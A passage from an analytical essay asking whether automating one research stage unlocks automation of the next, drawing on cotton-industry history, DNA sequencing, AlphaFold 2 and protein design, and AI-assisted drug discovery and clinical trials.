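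He mentions the cotton sequence only briefly, because economic historians already knew it well, and gives more space to machine tools. In 1900 Frederick Taylor and his colleagues showed a new steel that could cut hard metal at 80 to 100 feet a minute, compared with 18 to 22 before. Existing lathes couldn't withstand the strain or turn fast enough, so engineers redesigned their frames, gears and controls. Some of the changes went further than the new steel required. One replaced a crude system of pulleys with a lever-operated gear change, which also made the lathe more useful for other work.

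In Rosenberg's account, strikes and wartime shortages could act as focusing devices, just as imbalances could. He also suggests, in a footnote, that imbalances led to fewer inventions in farming because farmers saw the problems but usually lacked the training to solve them, whereas factories had mechanics on the spot. Many laboratories are more like farms in this respect. A biologist with a thousand untested hypotheses knows that testing is the bottleneck but probably can't build a robot to do it.

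The historian Thomas Hughes described a similar pattern in electrical systems in *Networks of Power* (1983). In military language a salient is a bulge in the front line, and Hughes's reverse salient is a component that has fallen behind the rest of a technical system and holds it back. (Mollick borrowed the term to describe the weaknesses of AI.) Engineers define the lag as a specific problem and try to solve it. In the 1880s, for example, Thomas Edison's direct-current networks couldn't send power far without a prohibitively expensive amount of copper. A rival system solved the problem with alternating current, using transformers to raise the voltage for transmission and lower it again at the other end. The new system lacked a practical motor, a reverse salient that Nikola Tesla's designs of 1888 helped to remove.

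Hughes's example suggests that removing one reverse salient in research may simply expose the next. It also suggests that the solution may replace the lagging component and much of the system around it, rather than make that component faster. Amodei hopes for something close to this second outcome when he writes of intelligence routing around its obstacles.

### Wages as the link between the stages

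Solving a known problem still takes money, and Allen argues that weavers' high wages made it worth spending on the power loom. Cheap yarn raised the demand for weavers, and between 1793 and 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had kept its 1770s ratio to building labourers' pay. As weavers' pay rose, manufacturers could save more by replacing them, so a worse machine could still be profitable.

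Allen quantifies this for one standard cotton cloth. In 1800–17 a piece sold for about 300 pence. Horrocks's loom alone would have woven it for 320 pence, at a loss. With a dressing machine, the loom broke even at 33 picks a minute, just below the speed it reached. If weavers had still earned 70% of a labourer's wage, as in about 1770, the cloth would have sold for 245 pence and the break-even speed would have been about 70 picks. Looms didn't run that fast until shortly before 1822, after two decades of commercial use. Allen concludes that without the weavers' high pay, perhaps nobody would have financed the loom.

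The close match between 33 and 35 picks suggests more precision than the estimates have. Allen took most of his costs from a study of mills built from 1815 onwards and projected them backwards, so an error of a few pence per piece would shift the break-even point. But errors of that size would not eliminate the difference between 33 and 70.

Allen's account explains why the loom became profitable better than why Cartwright started on it, because weavers' best years came after he began. According to a story told by Cartwright's daughter, he took up the idea in 1784 after hearing a gentleman from Manchester worry that Britain would soon spin more yarn than its weavers could use. If the story is true, Cartwright was responding to an expected imbalance, much as Rosenberg would predict. Rosenberg's theory and Allen's therefore fit together, since the imbalance drew inventors to the problem and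 wages determined when a solution was good enough to sell.

In Ulster's linen industry, low wages helped keep weaving manual for a generation after spinning could be mechanised. Manufacturers could spin flax by machine from 1825, and cotton power looms needed only minor changes to weave linen. Yet Irish linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s. Power looms spread only in the 1850s, after deaths and emigration in the Famine had reduced the workforce and pushed up wages. Allen acknowledges that technical problems may also have slowed adoption. Cheap labour could delay automation in research too, for instance where students do bench work for low pay.

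Allen's explanation of the jenny is more disputed than that of the power loom. He estimates that by the eighteenth century wages were up to two and a half times as high in England as in France, relative to the cost of capital. That mattered because a 24-spindle jenny cost about 70 shillings, while few spinning wheels were worth more than one shilling. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011) call his profit calculations implausible because he assumes that a household with a jenny would spin the same amount of yarn in far fewer hours, when it could equally have kept working and sold more. The Economic History Society's *Spinning little stories* adds that Jane Humphries and Ben Schneider found that hand spinning was very poorly paid, which undermines the claim that spinners had become expensive. Neither criticism addresses his evidence on weavers.

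### Links that break, and stories that leave them out

The flying shuttle may not have caused the first imbalance in the cotton story. *The Mechanization of English Cotton Textile Production*, a draft paper by Patrick O'Brien, traces the account of a full chain of imbalances to a history published in 1886, which claimed that the shuttle doubled a weaver's output. O'Brien puts the gain at about 30% for broadcloth and 10 to 17% for narrower cloths. The shuttle was also rare in cotton weaving until about 1750, well after Kay patented it.

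Inventors also did not turn to spinning in greater numbers. O'Brien finds that the share of recorded textile innovations meant to save labour in preparing and spinning fibre fell from 46% in 1720–33 to 23% in 1734–53, when the supposed yarn shortage should have raised it. The records are incomplete and count a trivial improvement the same as the jenny, so they can't rule out a response by a few important inventors. Still, they are a reason to trust the link from spinning to the power loom more than the link from the shuttle to the jenny.

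Some imbalances are never resolved. Rosenberg describes how armourers tried to keep up with firearms by making thicker plate, until a suit made for the duc de Guise in 1588 weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces. By the mid-seventeenth century, most infantry wore nothing stronger than leather. A large industry that relies on manual work doesn't always mechanise either. Bengal didn't, though Allen estimates that it made about 85 million pounds of cotton cloth a year in the mid-eighteenth century, when Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton.

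Histories of technology contain few cases like these because writers usually start with a successful machine and look back for the problem it solved. An imbalance that lasted for centuries has no inventor and no patent date, so it is easy to miss. John Styles, in *Fashion, Textiles and the Origins of Industrial Revolution*, observes that historians have treated hand spinning as a bottleneck waiting for removal and have studied the machines far more closely than the skills they replaced. Rosenberg, whose theory depends on historical examples, concedes that they "by themselves prove nothing". To estimate how often imbalances lead to automation, someone would have to list them first and then count how many did. The cotton industry shows that a cascade is possible, but it is very weak evidence of how likely one is.

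### How far research resembles cotton

If research follows the cotton pattern, automating one stage will at first create more manual work at the next. For example, a laboratory that receives more candidates than it can test will hire people before it buys robots. That hiring wouldn't show whether testing will later be automated or remain a permanent bottleneck. In 1812, 27 years after Cartwright's patent, power looms wove 1% of British cotton cloth, so an observer could reasonably have concluded that weaving would stay manual.

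Horrocks's loom also suggests that a machine can take over a stage before it works as fast as a person. A robot that handles samples at half a technician's speed may still be worth having if it runs all night. Its success may depend on mechanising some small preparatory job that nobody had thought of as a separate task, as the loom's depended on dressing the warp.

Nearly every pound of sound yarn could become cloth that somebody would buy, so when there was a surplus of yarn, manufacturers competed for weavers and pushed up their pay. A surplus of hypotheses may create no such competition for testing, because most of them would be wrong.

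Cloth was also far easier to check than research results are. The cloth in Allen's calculations had a standard specification of 29 yards long and 28 inches wide, with 84 weft threads to the inch. A buyer could measure a piece and count its threads within minutes of its leaving the loom, and a mechanic could see at once whether a new part had raised the speed or broken the yarn. The designer of an automated research stage may wait years to learn whether its results were right. This delay slows improvement, and other researchers may build on faulty results in the meantime.

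Cotton may be too pessimistic a guide to how soon automating one research stage leads to automating the next. A jenny couldn't weave, so the power loom needed its own inventors and decades of separate engineering, whereas a single LLM may be able to both write analysis code and design a test. Nobody could learn to build a loom by studying yarn either, but in a later cascade, software could learn from DNA sequences. Unlocking by transfer and by supply therefore played little part in the move from spinning to weaving, and the 60 years that move took are a better guide to laboratory equipment than to research done on a computer.

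## From DNA sequencing to protein structures to designed proteins

Molecular biology is a much clearer example than cotton of one automated stage supplying what was needed to automate the next. Machines that read DNA filled public archives with sequences. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on those sequences and an archive of known protein structures to predict the shapes of other proteins. Researchers now use such predictors to design proteins that don't exist in nature.

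DNA is a chain built from four kinds of chemical units, written as the letters A, C, G and T. Many genes encode a protein, a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Reading a gene reveals the order of the amino acids but not the shape they fold into.

### Reading DNA by machine

In the early 1980s, technicians read DNA by hand. They ran four chemical reactions on copies of a DNA fragment, separated the products by length on a slab of gel, exposed X-ray film to the products' radioactive labels, and read the letters off the film by eye. Machines in the late 1980s used fluorescent dyes instead of radioactive labels, so a laser and a computer could read the letters. By the late 1990s, machines ran the DNA through thin tubes called capillaries, so technicians no longer had to pour and load gels.

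The Human Genome Project, an international effort to read all of human DNA, finished in 2003. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give its approved cost as $3 billion, or about $1 per letter, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which funded much of the American work, has tracked the cost of sequencing at its centres since 2001.

| Date | Cost per human genome |
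|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95,263,072 |
| October 2007 | $7,147,571 |
| October 2009 | $70,333 |
| January 2012 | $7,666 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The cost fell 13-fold in the first six years and 100-fold in the next two, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments at once. The fragments were 75 to 150 letters long, down from 500 to 600, so the centres had to read each position about 30 times instead of six. Short fragments are also hard to put in order without a guide. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, the figures since 2008 assume that researchers can line the fragments up against an existing human genome. The Human Genome Project had already produced one with the older machines, and it helped make the new machines useful.

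Prices have continued to fall. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center puts the chemicals for one human genome at $60 on its highest-capacity machine, the UG200 from Ultima Genomics. NHGRI's $562 also covers labour, equipment and overheads, so the two figures aren't comparable. Neither figure includes the cost of interpreting the result. NHGRI also leaves out quality control and the search for variants, so its cost curve covers only one stage of research.

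Until 2009, human DNA made up less than half of what NHGRI's centres read. They also sequenced the chicken, the chimpanzee, the honeybee and the sea urchin, along with microbes from the human gut. That variety later helped researchers work out protein structures, because it gave them many versions of the same protein.

### Fifty years of protein structures

Machines needed structures as well as sequences to learn what folded proteins look like. The structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that crystallographers launched in 1971 with seven entries. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* reports that researchers at the time shared such data by mailing boxes of punched cards or magnetic tapes.

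Most of the structures came from X-ray crystallography. A researcher purifies the protein, gets it to crystallize, fires X-rays at the crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from how the X-rays scatter. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) says that a single structure takes months to years of work.

Around 2000, several countries set up structural genomics programmes that used robots to automate parts of this work, such as preparing large numbers of crystallisation trials. Deposits accelerated, and *The role of structural bioinformatics resources* reports that researchers added 9,250 structures in 2011, more than in the archive's first 25 years combined. Later, electron microscopes that image frozen proteins removed the need to grow crystals, which had been a bottleneck. The archive now holds more than 260,000 structures,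 according to *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*.

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) says DeepMind started with about 170,000 protein structures, though he has also given the figure as 150,000. Many proteins appear more than once, so the number of different proteins was nearer 100,000. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper from the Protein Data Bank's European branch, cites an estimate that repeating all the experiments behind the archive would cost about $19 billion, more than six times the budget of the Human Genome Project.

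By then cheap sequencing had revealed billions of protein sequences, nearly all without a known structure. This backlog made a method for predicting structures from sequences more valuable, but it didn't provide one. Biologists had been trying to develop such a method for 50 years.

### How AlphaFold 2 turns a sequence into a structure

One approach was to simulate the physical forces that make a protein fold. The calculations were too large for even moderate-sized proteins, and by about 2010 researchers had turned to statistics.

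The statistical approach relies on evolution. Suppose two amino acids are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes one bulkier, a second mutation that makes the other smaller may restore the fit. Across many species, the two positions therefore tend to change together. A program can compare many versions of the protein to look for such pairs and infer which parts of the chain lie close together. *Starting at Go* links the rise of these methods in the early 2000s to the rapid growth of DNA data.

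AlphaFold 2 combines this idea with known structures, using neural networks (programs that learn from examples).

1. It searches sequence databases for relatives of the target protein and lines them up in a table, with one row for each relative and one column for each position in the chain.
2. It searches the Protein Data Bank for structures of similar proteins that can serve as templates.
3. It builds another table, with an entry for every pair of positions, to record how the two relate in space.
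4. A network of 48 blocks updates both tables repeatedly and passes information between them. It considers positions in threes, because their distances have to be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
5. Another network arranges the amino acids in space. They all start at the same point, and the network moves and turns each one to form a structure.
6. The system feeds the result back through both networks several times to refine it.
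7. It then gives the position of each atom (except hydrogen), with a confidence score for each amino acid.

The networks learned by predicting structures from the Protein Data Bank and reducing the errors. Jumper and colleagues then used the trained system to predict structures for about 350,000 other sequences. They kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new version of AlphaFold 2 from scratch on both the real and predicted structures, which improved accuracy considerably.

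DeepMind also had a public test to aim at, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), which has run every two years since 1994. Its organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved, or are about to solve, but haven't released. Teams have three weeks to send back predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100 and depends on how many amino acids lie within set distances of their true positions.

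At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, according to *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) Jumper and colleagues also tested the system on 3,144 newer structures with no close match in its training data. The median error rose to 1.46 ångströms, perhaps partly because these were whole chains, whereas CASP scored sections of each protein separately.

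### Whether AlphaFold 2 needed both archives

Some of the firmest statements that the advance depended on experimental structures come from people who run the archives. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* describes the advance as impossible without those structures. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the work behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically" on open access to them.

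AlphaFold 2's failures are better evidence, at least for the role of sequences. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences. *A practical guide to FAIR data management* notes that AlphaFold 2 often does badly on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and on antibodies, which vary a great deal. Some later programs, such as ESMFold, don't look up related sequences for each prediction, but they learned from millions of sequences during training.

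Only automation could have made the sequence archive so large. Encoding a billion proteins of 300 amino acids each takes 900 billion letters of DNA. Reading each letter once would have cost about $4.8 billion at NHGRI's price in September 2001 and about $6,300 at its price in February 2020, a few months before CASP14. This rough calculation ignores repeat readings and DNA that doesn't code for proteins.

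The structure archive depended much more on human labour than the sequence data did. People chose the proteins, produced them and worked out why so many failed to crystallise. Automated sequencing therefore supplied only one of the two datasets, and researchers, with some help from machines, supplied the other. This is a weaker precedent for a cascade of automation than it first appears, because the next field may not have a database built from half a century of manual work.

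The data alone weren't enough either. The first version of AlphaFold won CASP13 in 2018 using much the same archives, but Kohli writes that it wasn't accurate enough to be scientifically useful. The team redesigned the network almost completely before CASP14. The CASP14 result came 12 years after the switch to faster sequencing machines in 2008 and 49 years after the founding of the Protein Data Bank.

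### What researchers did with 200 million predictions

In 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put about 300,000 predicted structures online. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* reports that the collection has since grown to more than 214 million. *AlphaFold*, a company retrospective by Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025), states that determining these structures by experiment would have taken hundreds of millions of years. That figure follows if each structure takes a year or more, but nobody planned to determine most of them that way, so it doesn't show how much time researchers saved.

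The predictions also need updating. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of 20,504 full-length human structures, about 3%, conflicted with the June 2025 edition of the reference catalogue of protein sequences. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025*, report that the database had fallen several years behind that catalogue before an update realigned them.

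A better measure of AlphaFold 2's effect comes from *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study by the Innovation Growth Lab, which researches innovation policy. The study covers about 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson traced the work that cited three core AlphaFold 2 papers, directly or through other papers. They then compared researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 with others in structural biology, including some who had adopted other leading methods. They matched researchers on their earlier records, to reduce the chance that any difference arose only because AlphaFold 2 attracted people who were already more productive.

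| Outcome | Difference associated with AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|
| Experimental structures submitted | 45–49% more |
| Papers per researcher | 2.5% more |
| Papers per laboratory | 5.1% more (marginally significant) |
| Citations per paper | 28.9% more |
| Likelihood that clinical articles cite a paper | about double |
| Clinical citations at the level of researchers | no significant difference |

These are associations, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't rule out hidden differences between the groups, such as better funding. They also treat a citation as a sign of use, which overstates how many researchers relied on the tool day to day. Google DeepMind's retrospective, published the same day, repeats the finding that clinical citations doubled for papers but leaves out that there was no clear effect for researchers.

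AlphaFold 2 is associated with more experiments to determine protein structures, and one likely reason is that its predictions make those experiments easier. In crystallography, the detector records how strongly the crystal scatters X-rays but loses part of the information needed to calculate the structure. A good predicted model gives researchers a starting point for recovering that information. Tsitsa and colleagues list this among the common uses of the database. AlphaFold 2 may therefore be speeding up the same kind of experiment that supplied its training data.

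The structures associated with AlphaFold 2 also tended to be less like known ones, though their resolution was lower. The authors suggest that having a prediction makes it less risky to study an unfamiliar protein. Hao and co-workers found the opposite tendency, a narrowing of topics among scientists who use AI, but they were describing a pattern across science rather than choices within one field.

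The gap between 45% more structures and 2.5% more papers is what Amdahl's law would predict, since determining a structure is only one part of a biology project. But paper counts are a crude measure of progress, and a paper with a structure may be worth more than one without.

### From predicting proteins to designing them

Protein design reverses the problem. The designer starts with a job, such as sticking to a particular spot on a virus, and looks for a sequence that folds into the right shape to do it.

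RFdiffusion, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, was built from RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor similar to AlphaFold 2. The laboratory added random noise to structures from the Protein Data Bank and trained the network to remove it. Given pure noise, the trained network produces the backbone of a new protein. Another program, ProteinMPNN, generates an amino acid sequence that should fold into that backbone. AlphaFold 2 then predicts the sequence's shape, and the designer discards the sequence if the prediction doesn't match the intended backbone. This preliminary check would otherwise take an experiment. Researchers must still make the proteins that pass and measure in the laboratory whether they bind.

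Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023), in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*, tested 95 designs against each of five targets and found that 19% bound, which they estimated was roughly a hundred times the success rate of their laboratory's earlier method. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its AlphaProteo system had success rates of 9% to 88% on seven targets but failed on an eighth. Pacesa, Nickel and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft*, reported success rates of 10% to 100%, depending on the target. BindCraft runs AlphaFold 2 backwards, adjusting a sequence until the network predicts that it will bind.

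The ranges are hard to compare because each group chose its own targets and threshold for success, but the improvement over earlier methods is too large for those choices to explain. A laboratory needs robots or mass screening to find a binder when one test in 500 succeeds, but at a 19% success rate it needs only about five tests on average, which one person can do by hand. Better candidates can therefore speed up a project while reducing the demand for automated testing, although a laboratory that wants thousands of different binders would still have reason to buy robots.

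Binding is also one of the easier functions to design into a protein. An enzyme has to speed up a chemical reaction, which requires holding several atoms in exactly the right places as the reaction proceeds, and a drug has to work safely in a patient.

### A structure is not a function

Kohli says AlphaFold hasn't solved how proteins change shape or what roles they play. Haemoglobin, for example, changes shape as it picks up oxygen in the lungs and releases it elsewhere in the body, and a single predicted structure can't explain how that works. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences*, a 2026 review, adds that a single static prediction doesn't fully capture the chemical changes that cells make to proteins after building them.

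Medical genetics has a backlog for a related reason. Sequencing a patient turns up many differences from the reference genome, and for most of the rare ones nobody knows whether they cause disease. Geneticists call the unexplained ones "variants of uncertain significance", and they accumulate faster as sequencing gets cheaper.

DeepMind built AlphaMissense to predict whether variants that swap one amino acid for another are harmful. It combines information about protein structure with evidence from evolution, since a position that has stayed the same across many species is probably important. Cheng, Novati and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate proteome-wide missense variant effect prediction with AlphaMissense*, estimated that experts had classified only about 2% of the 4 million such variants seen in people. The model labelled 89% of all 71 million possible variants as likely benign or likely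 harmful, using cut-offs that gave 90% precision on variants with known effects. Roughly one label in ten was therefore wrong even in that test, which is too many for a diagnosis to rely on the label alone. Confirming a label takes laboratory tests or evidence from patients, but a rare variant may occur in only a handful of families.

Whole cells are harder to model. In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis named a "virtual cell" among the goals of digital biology, and several groups have trained large models to predict how a cell's gene activity changes when someone switches a gene on or off. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods, including one that predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each separately. None of the seven did better than the simple methods. Newer models may do better, but the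 data remain much harder to use than protein structures.

Two laboratories that determine the structure of the same protein will usually get nearly the same answer. But a cell's response to a treatment depends on the type of cell, how the laboratory grew it, the dose and the time of measurement, so two laboratories may get different results even when neither has made a mistake. In addition, the usual way of measuring gene activity in a single cell destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after treatment.

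### Why few fields have a Protein Data Bank

Other sciences have large databases, but few combine the features that made the Protein Data Bank so useful for training AI.

Entries in the Protein Data Bank follow one standard format. *The data universe of structural biology* describes how crystallographers developed the format in the 1990s, with definitions covering the experiment, the chemistry and the resulting structure, and ways to enforce consistency. The current version defines more than 4,400 kinds of data item, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank*, and a program can read the files without any knowledge of biology. Staff check each new entry before adding it.

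Researchers also had to contribute their data. *Protein Data Bank*, a paper from the consortium that runs the archive, notes that most journals won't publish a new structure unless the researchers deposit the coordinates and the data behind them, and many funders require the same. These rules solved a problem most data-sharing schemes face, where the person who tidies up the data does the work and other people get most of the benefit. The US government has funded the archive continuously since 1971, according to *Updated resources for exploring experimentally-determined PDB structures and Computed Structure Models* (Burley, Bhatt and colleagues, 2024).

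CASP, a blind test held every two years, provided a clear score. Such a test needs a steady supply of correct answers that nobody has published yet, and structural biologists produced enough of them. It would be much harder to organise in a field where the right answer takes ten years to arrive or where experts disagree about what counts as right.

Many fields are still working on the first step. *FAIR data for optical tweezers experiments* proposes a data standard for experiments that use laser beams to hold and pull on single molecules. It cites the Protein Data Bank as a model and stresses that depositing data became compulsory because structural biologists pressed for it. A field that agrees on a standard now could fill an archive faster than crystallographers did, especially if robots run the experiments. But its researchers would first have to agree on what to measure and under what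 conditions, which is still an open scientific question for something like a cell's response to a drug.

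## Drug discovery and the clinical trial stage

The pharmaceutical industry automated parts of its research decades before AlphaFold, with disappointing results. A drug project usually begins with a target, a molecule in the body that seems to drive a disease. Chemists make compounds that might act on it, test them on isolated proteins, cells and animals, and choose one preclinical candidate. Clinical trials come next. Phase 1 checks safety in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for the right dose and early signs of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the company may sell it.

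### More compounds, fewer drugs per dollar

Combinatorial chemistry joins molecular building blocks in many combinations at once instead of making compounds one by one. High-throughput screening uses robots to test a whole library of compounds against a protein. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that combinatorial chemistry let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year by the end of the 1990s, and that high-throughput screening cut the cost of testing a library tenfold from the mid-1990s. The pair looks like a case of unlocking by demand, since a library is useless until someone tests it. Neither technique showed whether a compound would help patients, so clinical trials were still needed.

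However, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950, a hundredfold fall over 60 years, according to a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and three colleagues, summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. They called the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because it is the reverse of Moore's law, which describes the exponential improvement of computer chips.

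The fall in new drugs per dollar of R&D stopped around 2010. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell reports that the FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until then and has approved roughly twice as many since. Drugs per dollar have recovered modestly, but each new drug tends to suit fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

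Counting approvals is a crude way to measure progress, because a COVID vaccine counts the same as a cancer drug that adds little benefit. Approval also required less evidence in 1960 than it does today, so part of the hundredfold fall reflects higher standards.

Past success explains some of it too. When a patent expires, other companies sell the drug as a generic, often at about a tenth of the price. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and fill more than 90% now. Anyone developing a new antidepressant has to beat old ones that work and cost very little, so companies move to diseases where research has had less success. The same may soon happen in lung fibrosis. *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, in Drug Discovery News, reports that two of the existing drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, will be hard to displace once their patents expire,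 despite their side effects and limited benefits.

### Why a better test can beat a bigger library

Generics explain why companies moved to harder diseases, but not why such large gains in chemistry and screening helped so little there. Scannell and Bosley point to predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches the ranking that trials in patients would give. They measure it as a correlation, where 0 means the test is no guide and 1 means it ranks the candidates perfectly.

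Suppose that 1% of the compounds in a huge library would work in patients, and that a laboratory sends only its top scorers to trials. Scannell and Bosley's model for a single test, in which test scores and patient results both follow bell curves, gives these chances that a compound sent to trials will work:

| Correlation between test and patients | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
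|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

With a correlation of 0.1, screening a hundred times as many compounds barely changes the odds of success. At 0.4, screening ten times as many raises the chance of success from 14% to 21%, but a slightly better test, with a correlation of 0.5, raises it to 23% with no extra screening. Screening a hundred times as many compounds would help more than the better test in this example, but Scannell and Bosley find conditions in which it would not. They suggest that most people in drug discovery would regard a tenfold increase in screening as large and a 0.1 change in correlation as indistinguishable from noise.

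Replacing one good test with several poor ones means screening more candidates to find each good candidate. In another of the paper's examples, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. One test with a correlation of 0.9 finds a good candidate for every 14 screened. Two tests at 0.7 need 33, and three at 0.6 need 70.

An extra test can even worsen the choice of drug candidates if it closely tracks an earlier test but correlates only weakly with results in patients. This is a danger with AI, because a model that learns to predict a laboratory test's outcome very accurately may still predict results in patients no better than the test does.

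Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average validity of the tests in use has fallen over time. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human responses well, so they led to good drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, which left little reason to use the models again. Researchers still work on Alzheimer's disease and advanced cancers, for which the models are poor. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal research carried over to randomised trials in people.

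This account of Eroom's law remains a hypothesis. The model shows that a small fall in validity could cancel a large gain in volume, but nobody has measured whether validity fell that much. Measuring it would require giving patients many compounds, including ones that failed the laboratory tests. The recovery since 2010 fits the hypothesis. Genetic tests made it easier to find patients who share a simple genetic cause of disease, and researchers can build models that predict well for those diseases. This was also a small cascade, because genetic data helped improve a later stage. The approach has worked much less well for common diseases with many causes.

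In cotton, an obvious imbalance eventually attracted inventors and money. Drug companies can see their bottleneck just as clearly, but Scannell argues that they have a weak incentive to fix it. A company can patent a molecule, but if it pays for a better disease model and uses it to find a mechanism that works in patients, competitors learn about the mechanism from the trial and can use it without having paid for the model. So companies spend their money on more molecules. In 2018, about 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials based on cell and animal tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate.

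### Two AI-designed drugs in late trials

The most closely watched AI-designed drug is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Peking Union Medical College Hospital's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* says that the disease affects about 5 million people and that patients survive three to four years on average after diagnosis.

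AI helped find the target for rentosertib and design the molecule. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's programs identified TNIK, a protein that promotes scarring, and another generated compounds to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes how the second program used the structure of part of TNIK to propose molecules that would form a hydrogen bond at one spot and fill a deep pocket nearby. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the team went from target to preclinical candidate in about 18 months. A Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy participants followed.

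The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 centres in China. Doctors assigned them at random to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither doctors nor patients knew who was taking what. The trial mainly checked safety, by counting patients who had at least one adverse event. It attracted attention for its result on forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.

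AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by an average of 20.3 ml on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). The gain is encouraging because lung capacity normally declines in this disease. But each group had only about 18 patients. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a difference of 119 ml between the groups, with an interval from about −11 to 248 ml, so chance could explain it. The data on quality of life were largely inconclusive. An earlier company release, which Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements* covered, had put the placebo group's loss at 62.3 ml, about three times the published figure.

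The phase 3 trial should settle the question by comparing rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026, two months after announcing the start of the trial. Zuojun Xu, who leads the trial, expects approval three to four years after the trial starts if all goes well, which would be around 2029 or 2030.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is much closer to reaching patients. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two Phase 3 trials, 33.4% and 25.2% of patients had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1% on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a third trial the figure was over 35%, more than 2.5 times the rate for the rival drug Sotyktu. The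 FDA has accepted Takeda's application and is due to decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Zasocitinib shows that software can help produce a very good drug, but it is weak evidence that AI has eased the bottleneck. An existing drug, Sotyktu, already blocked the same protein, TYK2, so doctors knew that blocking it helps people with psoriasis. The new molecule had to block TYK2 better, which is mostly a chemistry problem. Rentosertib is the harder test because nobody had tried a TNIK blocker in patients before. Scannell also points out that the label "AI" now covers computational chemistry and other methods that drug companies have used for decades.

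It is too early to compare success rates phase by phase. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) noted in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that few AI-discovered or AI-designed drugs had reached human trials. Once enough have, the Phase 2 success rate will be more informative than the Phase 1 rate. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate a compound, and better chemistry can help with that. In Phase 2, a drug can fail because it acts on the wrong target.

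### What a one-year discovery stage would save

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) write that it usually takes five to six years or more to get from discovery to a preclinical candidate. *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, an article about Insilico's drug, says the whole process often takes more than ten years.

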